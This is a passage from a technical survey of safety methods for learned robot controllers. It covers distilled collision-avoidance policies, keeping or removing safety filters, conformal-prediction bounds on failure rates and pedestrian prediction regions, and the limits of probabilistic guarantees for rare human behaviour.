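Distillation prevented collisions in the training setting with either algorithm, so the choice of algorithm matters less for safety than the invented near-collisions do. Adding RL to distillation helped the larger team reach more goals but caused more collisions. Doubling the weight on distillation cut the collision rate for 16 robots from 7.0% to 1.3% without reducing the share of goals reached.

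With three robots and four obstacles, policies that observed the whole scene had collisions in 7.3% of episodes for velocity-controlled robots and 8.3% for acceleration-controlled ones. Every collision was with an obstacle, usually because a robot cut into the margin in a narrow gap. The local policies waited instead, so 5 to 7% of the robots didn't reach their goals. The filtered reference controller did no better.

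Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the local policies also had a different network, which uses attention to combine information about any number of nearby objects. In a separate test, a policy with this network and unlimited sensing range also had no collisions in the hardest setting, so the network may explain more of the difference than the sensing range does.

The barrier reward from CBF-RL did much worse in these teams. With three acceleration-controlled robots, four obstacles and local sensing, 44% of episodes had collisions and the robots reached only 11% of their goals. Every route through a crowded crossing approaches some boundary, so a reward that penalizes approaches discourages every route. The researchers tuned the reward's weight with a single run per setting, and more tuning might improve the result.

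### Larger teams and real quadrotors

Because each robot runs the same network, a policy trained with three robots can run on a larger team without retraining. With two obstacles, teams of up to eight robots had no collisions. When starts and goals were random, the collision rate stayed below 1% for up to 16 robots and reached 3.3% at 20. When the robots started on a circle and all had to cross the middle, collisions began with more than 12 robots. Under the bound, team size matters because larger teams produce situations that the distillation data rarely contain.

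The researchers then flew groups of three and five small quadrotors at a fixed height without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening between obstacles because the policy had steered them together, not because of tracking errors.

These hardware flights took place under gentle conditions. The drones flew in a scaled-down arena at half the training speed relative to the arena's size, and the policy treated each obstacle as having almost twice its real radius. In three flights, the obstacles were virtual. A motion-capture system measured the positions, and a ground computer calculated what each drone would have sensed. In the successful flights, no two drones came closer than 18 cm. Their propellers would touch at 13 cm.

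### Keeping the filter or removing it

A valid filter prevents any mistake by the task policy from causing a failure. Without the filter, the policy itself has to avoid failure in every situation it enters, including those caused by its own earlier mistakes. Safety then has to be proven for a network that also pursues a goal, rather than for a component that only enforces safety.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) show in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* how much a designer can gain by keeping the filter. They first prove that a simple controller can hold the machine inside a small region around a resting state. They then use RL to train a fallback policy to reach that region quickly and safely. The filter simulates this fallback, as model predictive shielding does, so the designer doesn't have to prove anything about the fallback policy itself. The task policy trains with the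 filter as its last layer.

This method was safe in every test and earned more reward than all the baselines on two tasks, lane keeping and an aerobatic loop by a quadrotor with ten state variables. Its guarantee requires known dynamics and covers only a single machine. The trained policy is the best only among those that the fallback can protect, so a better fallback policy can allow higher performance. Yun and colleagues similarly measure how much a filter reduces performance by the size of the safe set it can certify. This is consistent with the result by Oh and colleagues that a filter does not reduce performance when it covers the whole maximal safe set.

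Removing the filter makes most sense when the filter is unreliable. Yang and colleagues argue that noisy estimates of a robot's position make a runtime filter unreliable, whereas a policy can learn to act safely on noisy observations. For teams of robots, the main obstacle to keeping the filter is its centralized computation, but the Backup-Horizon filter avoids this with one broadcast per step and keeps its safety proof. Robots that can exchange at least that much information therefore have less reason to remove the filter.

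Designers can also combine the two approaches by training a policy to need few corrections and leaving the filter on. Fine-tuning with the Backup-Horizon filter reduced the need for corrections in this way. For a distilled policy, each robot can calculate its own share of the residual without solving an optimization problem. Gadipudi and colleagues plan to use the residual to decide where the policy needs more distillation. A residual that grows too large could also trigger a fallback, though they haven't tested that.

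Removing the filter is riskier when there are opponents. In the tests without a filter by Yang, Xu and Gadipudi, the other agents were either absent or running the same kind of policy. A hostile agent could deliberately push a robot into states that the distillation data rarely cover, and a value of $C$ measured among teammates would no longer apply.

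## Estimating how often a learned system will fail

A safety filter that is a neural network doesn't guarantee safety, because its safety values may be wrong in some states. A designer can instead run the complete system many times and calculate how often it is likely to fail. The usual tool is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of past results to bound the next one. It needs no model of how the system works, but the next result has to come from the same distribution as the sample.

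### From simulated runs to a bound

Hu tested a belief-space filter in the 18-dimensional road-crossing scenario. Each of 20,000 ten-second runs began in a random state that the learned filter rated as safe, and the person crossing the road followed a fixed adversarial policy. A run's score was its smallest safety margin, and the 438 runs with negative scores counted as failures.

If someone adds one more run of the same kind and ranks all 20,001 scores, the new run is equally likely to take any place. It can fail only if it is among the 439 lowest, so its chance of failure is at most 439/20,001, or about 2.2%. But this figure is an average over all possible test sets, and a particular set could contain unusually few failures. To account for this, Hu uses Lin and Bansal's binomial condition, which requires that if the true failure rate were $\epsilon$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures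 in $N$ runs would be at most $\beta$. With $N=20{,}000$, $k=438$ and $\beta=0.00001$, the smallest $\epsilon$ that meets the condition is 2.66%. At that rate, a tester would expect 532 failures and would see 438 or fewer in only about one in 100,000 such tests. The certified safety rate is therefore 97.34%, slightly below the 97.81% observed.

Requiring high confidence lowers the certified figure only slightly. With $\beta=0.05$, the same results would certify about 97.6%. The number of runs matters more. The failure rate would be almost the same with 22 failures in 1,000 runs, but those results would certify only about 95%. Even 20,000 runs without any failure would certify no more than 99.94%.

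A designer can raise the certified rate by accepting only starting states with a higher safety value. When Hu raised the minimum value from 0.1 to 0.7, the certified rate rose to 98.7%. However, this shrinks the safe set everywhere, even where the filter already works well.

### Certifying only where inference is reliable

In 338 of the 438 failures, the person had acted outside the set of actions the car treated as possible. Hu's inference-aware test is meant to exclude the starting states that lead to such runs. A classifier trained on a million simulated starts predicts whether the car's inference will hold for the whole run. Of another 200,000 starts, it rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%.

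Hu then sampled 20,000 starting states that the classifier accepted and applied the same binomial condition. This time there were 107 failures, which certifies 99.21% safety. The result holds even if the classifier accepts a bad starting state, because any failure that follows counts among the 107. But the classifier must not learn from the certification runs, or it could exclude the starting states that led to failure.

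The certificate doesn't cover the rejected states. After a rejection, a driver-assistance system could hand control back to the driver or switch to a more cautious filter, if it has one certified for that state. Hu measured how often the car would reject a starting state, but not how safely the driver or the backup filter would handle it.

Part of the gain therefore comes from narrowing the claim to about 95% of the starts. If every rejected start counted as a failure, the certified rate over all starts would be $0.9533\times 99.21\%$, or about 94.6%, which is below the direct test's 97.34%. To match the direct test, the driver or backup filter would have to avoid failure in about 59% of the rejected starts. That is a modest requirement, but the car is also most likely to misread the other person in these situations.

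The narrowing is still more efficient than raising the minimum safety value. When Hu raised that value to certify the same rate without the classifier, the filter rejected many more starts.

### A bound for the tested opponent

Hu's bound, unlike a worst-case guarantee, covers only the opponent policy used in the test. Hu expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures, but a stronger adversary might cause many more. In the earlier crossing experiments, the belief-space policy rarely failed against a simulated person walking to a goal, but it failed in over a third of runs against the least restricted adversary. A tester who used only the walking person could have certified a low failure rate without learning how often the policy failed against the adversary.

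In return, the statistical bound doesn't require the inference hypothesis to hold or the learned safety values to be correct. If either is wrong during the test, the resulting failures are counted. Worst-case proofs for learned filters usually have to assume that such errors don't occur.

### Regions around predicted trajectories

Conformal prediction can also tell a planner how far to stay from a person's predicted position. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, start with a neural network that predicts where pedestrians will walk. They compare its predictions with $K$ recorded trajectories that it didn't train on, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The radius of the region is the error in place

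$$p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\bar\delta)\rceil$$

A new pedestrian then stays within this radius of the predicted position with probability at least $1-\bar\delta$. The planner adds the radius to its usual safety distance.

This covers one moment, so the researchers divide the permitted failure probability by $T$ for a trip of $T$ steps. With 2,000 recordings, 20 steps and a 5% limit for the whole trip, the limit for each step is 0.25%, so the radius is the 1,996th smallest error, or the fifth largest. With a 5% limit on a single step, it would be the 1,901st smallest.

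The division makes the regions larger than the target requires. Of 500 new trajectories, 498 stayed inside their regions for all 20 steps, when 475 would have met the target. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs, and the limit was five. For this test, Lindemann and colleagues let the planner relax the distance constraint when it couldn't otherwise find a plan, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

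*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses prediction regions that adapt during operation. It builds them into a shield for a robot that sees only part of the state.

### When the robot changes what people do

Lindemann and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the robot's motion doesn't affect the pedestrians. Hu makes a similar assumption about the filter. But a recording of someone crossing in front of a slow car doesn't show what the person would do if the car accelerated. New recordings don't fully solve this, because they change the radius, which changes the car's plan, which changes people's behaviour again.

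Suppose that pedestrians stray further from their predicted paths when a car passes closer. If the car plans with a radius of $r$ metres, the radius needed to contain 90% of pedestrians is $1.2-0.2r$ metres. A cautious car starts with $r=2$, and its recordings suggest that 0.8 m is enough. When it switches to 0.8 m, pedestrians stray more and the car would need 1.04 m. Further rounds of recording give 0.992 m and 1.002 m, and the radius settles at 1 m. In some earlier rounds, the radius is too small to contain 90% of pedestrians.

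Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate in rounds like these. They prove that the process settles if a change in one round's radius causes a smaller change in the next round's radius, as in the example, where the change shrinks to a fifth of its size. They also average each new radius with the previous one to prevent sudden jumps. In one version, they also retrain the predictor in every round.

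The method was tested on simulated vehicles that had to get past each other. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used conformal regions, and its predictions were allowed to miss up to 15% of the time. In the three-vehicle test, all three used them, and the limit was 10%.

| Method | Misses, 2 vehicles | Success | Misses, 3 vehicles | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
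| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.35% | 96.5% | 11.03% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three, so a designer can't assume that errors from old data will be on the cautious side. With two vehicles, recalibration mainly prevented deadlocks, but collisions rose from none to 1.5% (three in 200 runs) when the predictor was also retrained.

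Repeated calibration without retraining was less reliable. With three vehicles, it slightly exceeded the 10% limit, and when Binny and Dixit ran it for more rounds, the regions started changing again. The safety guarantee applies only once the vehicles' behaviour has settled, so stopping during a temporary lull could give false assurance.

### Allowing for the reaction in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want every round to be safe, including the early ones. Before the robot adopts a new plan, they calculate how much the change could alter other agents' behaviour and enlarge the radius accordingly:

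$$r_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ q+\kappa\,|r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}|$$

Here $q$ is the radius calibrated on the latest recordings. The factor $\kappa$ combines how strongly the plan reacts to the radius and how strongly the other agents react to the plan. If $q$ is smaller than the old radius, the smallest safe choice is

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa\, r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}$$

In the pedestrian example, $\kappa$ is 0.2, so the car reduces its radius from 2 m to $(0.8+0.4)/1.2=1$ m. It reaches the right radius in one round and never uses one that is too small.

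The guarantee requires a first radius that is already safe and a valid limit on how strongly people react. Nobody knows that limit for real pedestrians. A designer could estimate it from data, but if some people react more strongly than estimated, the enlarged region may still be too small.

In a simulated test with a car and a pedestrian, the target was to keep 90% of pedestrian trajectories inside the region. The method met the target in every round while the radius shrank to about 0.78 m. With a single calibration, the radius was about 0.54 m and almost no trajectories stayed inside. With recalibration but no extra allowance, the share inside also fell to nearly zero in the early rounds before recovering. These figures aren't collision rates. The simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, so many trajectories that left the region may have involved no danger.

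In a second test, a drone flew among five others and its radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m. All four methods avoided collisions in every run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had trained with partners that avoid collisions, so the drones' behaviour hardly shifted. The radius settled even though the test used $\kappa=0.6$ and the proof that it settles requires a value below 1/3.

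Behaviour can shift for reasons unrelated to the robot's plan. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms as causes of shift, along with interaction between agents. It uses generative models and robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the prediction regions to account for distributions close to the one in the recordings.

### Gaussian processes

A planner can also learn a model of what it doesn't know, for example with a Gaussian process, as in one of the equilibrium-learning methods. The model assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, so its predictions are most certain near past measurements. In a common version, if the standard deviation starts at 1, one exact measurement reduces the variance at distance $d$ from it to $1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. The standard deviation is then 0.47 at a distance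 of $\ell/2$ but 0.99 at $2\ell$, where the measurement gives almost no information.

*Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties* (Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) uses this to learn how other agents' motion differs from a simple model. At each step, the safety filter calculates a range that should contain the difference with a chosen probability, and requires the barrier condition to hold across the whole range. The filter still only has to solve a quadratic program, so it can run in real time. In simulations where about half of the other agents drove blindly towards their goals, the robot stayed safe much more often than with a filter that ignored the uncertainty.

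Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020), in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, model behaviour instead of motion. Their robot learns a reward that all agents share, and predicts that the others will favour actions with a high estimated value. In a simulation of a Mars rover among 19 others that made no attempt to avoid danger, their method was safer than the alternatives they tested. But the robot avoids only dangers one step ahead, so it can enter a state from which a later collision is unavoidable. The assumption of a shared reward also doesn't hold for drivers in traffic.

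### Rare events

These models depend on how well a normal distribution describes people's deviations. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, tested this on drone recordings of cars on German highways. They made the test easy by revealing each driver's target lane and using only situations similar to those in the training data. The normal distribution was reasonably accurate for deviations with a probability of 1% or more, but could be wrong by orders of magnitude for rarer ones. Mixtures of up to four normal distributions did no better.

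A small group of unusual drivers can cause errors this large. Suppose one driver in a thousand is distracted, and that group's deviations have three times the usual standard deviation. Across all drivers, deviations of more than two usual standard deviations become only about 1% more common, so the normal distribution still appears to fit. But deviations of more than five usual standard deviations become about 170 times as common, rising from one in 1.7 million to one in 10,000.

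A planner that fails once in 1,000 ten-second periods would have a safety violation about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems need at most one failure in 100 million of these periods, or one in about 32 years of continuous driving.

Methods that assume no particular distribution have to observe rare events to estimate them. In the highway data, the amount of driving needed grew in proportion to the rarity of the event. By extrapolation, accurate bounds at one in 100 million would take trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the US drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. Conformal prediction has a similar limit, since certifying a failure rate of one in 100 million at Hu's confidence level would take about 1.15 billion runs without a failure. That many runs might be possible in simulation, but the certificate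 would then depend on how realistically the simulated people behave.

Engineers often reach very low failure rates with redundancy. If two independent sensors each fail once in 10,000 times, they fail together only once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for predicting people, because the predictions aren't independent. If a driver swerves without warning, all the predictors are likely to be wrong at once.

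They propose behavioural contracts instead, like those between automated agents. For example, a contract could forbid a driver from pretending to yield and then speeding up to hit the merging car. Cheng (2021), in *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, develops the idea into a planner in which agents signal their intentions and take on loose responsibilities learned from data. The planner doesn't have to estimate how often a driver will break the contract, but its guarantee doesn't cover a driver who does.
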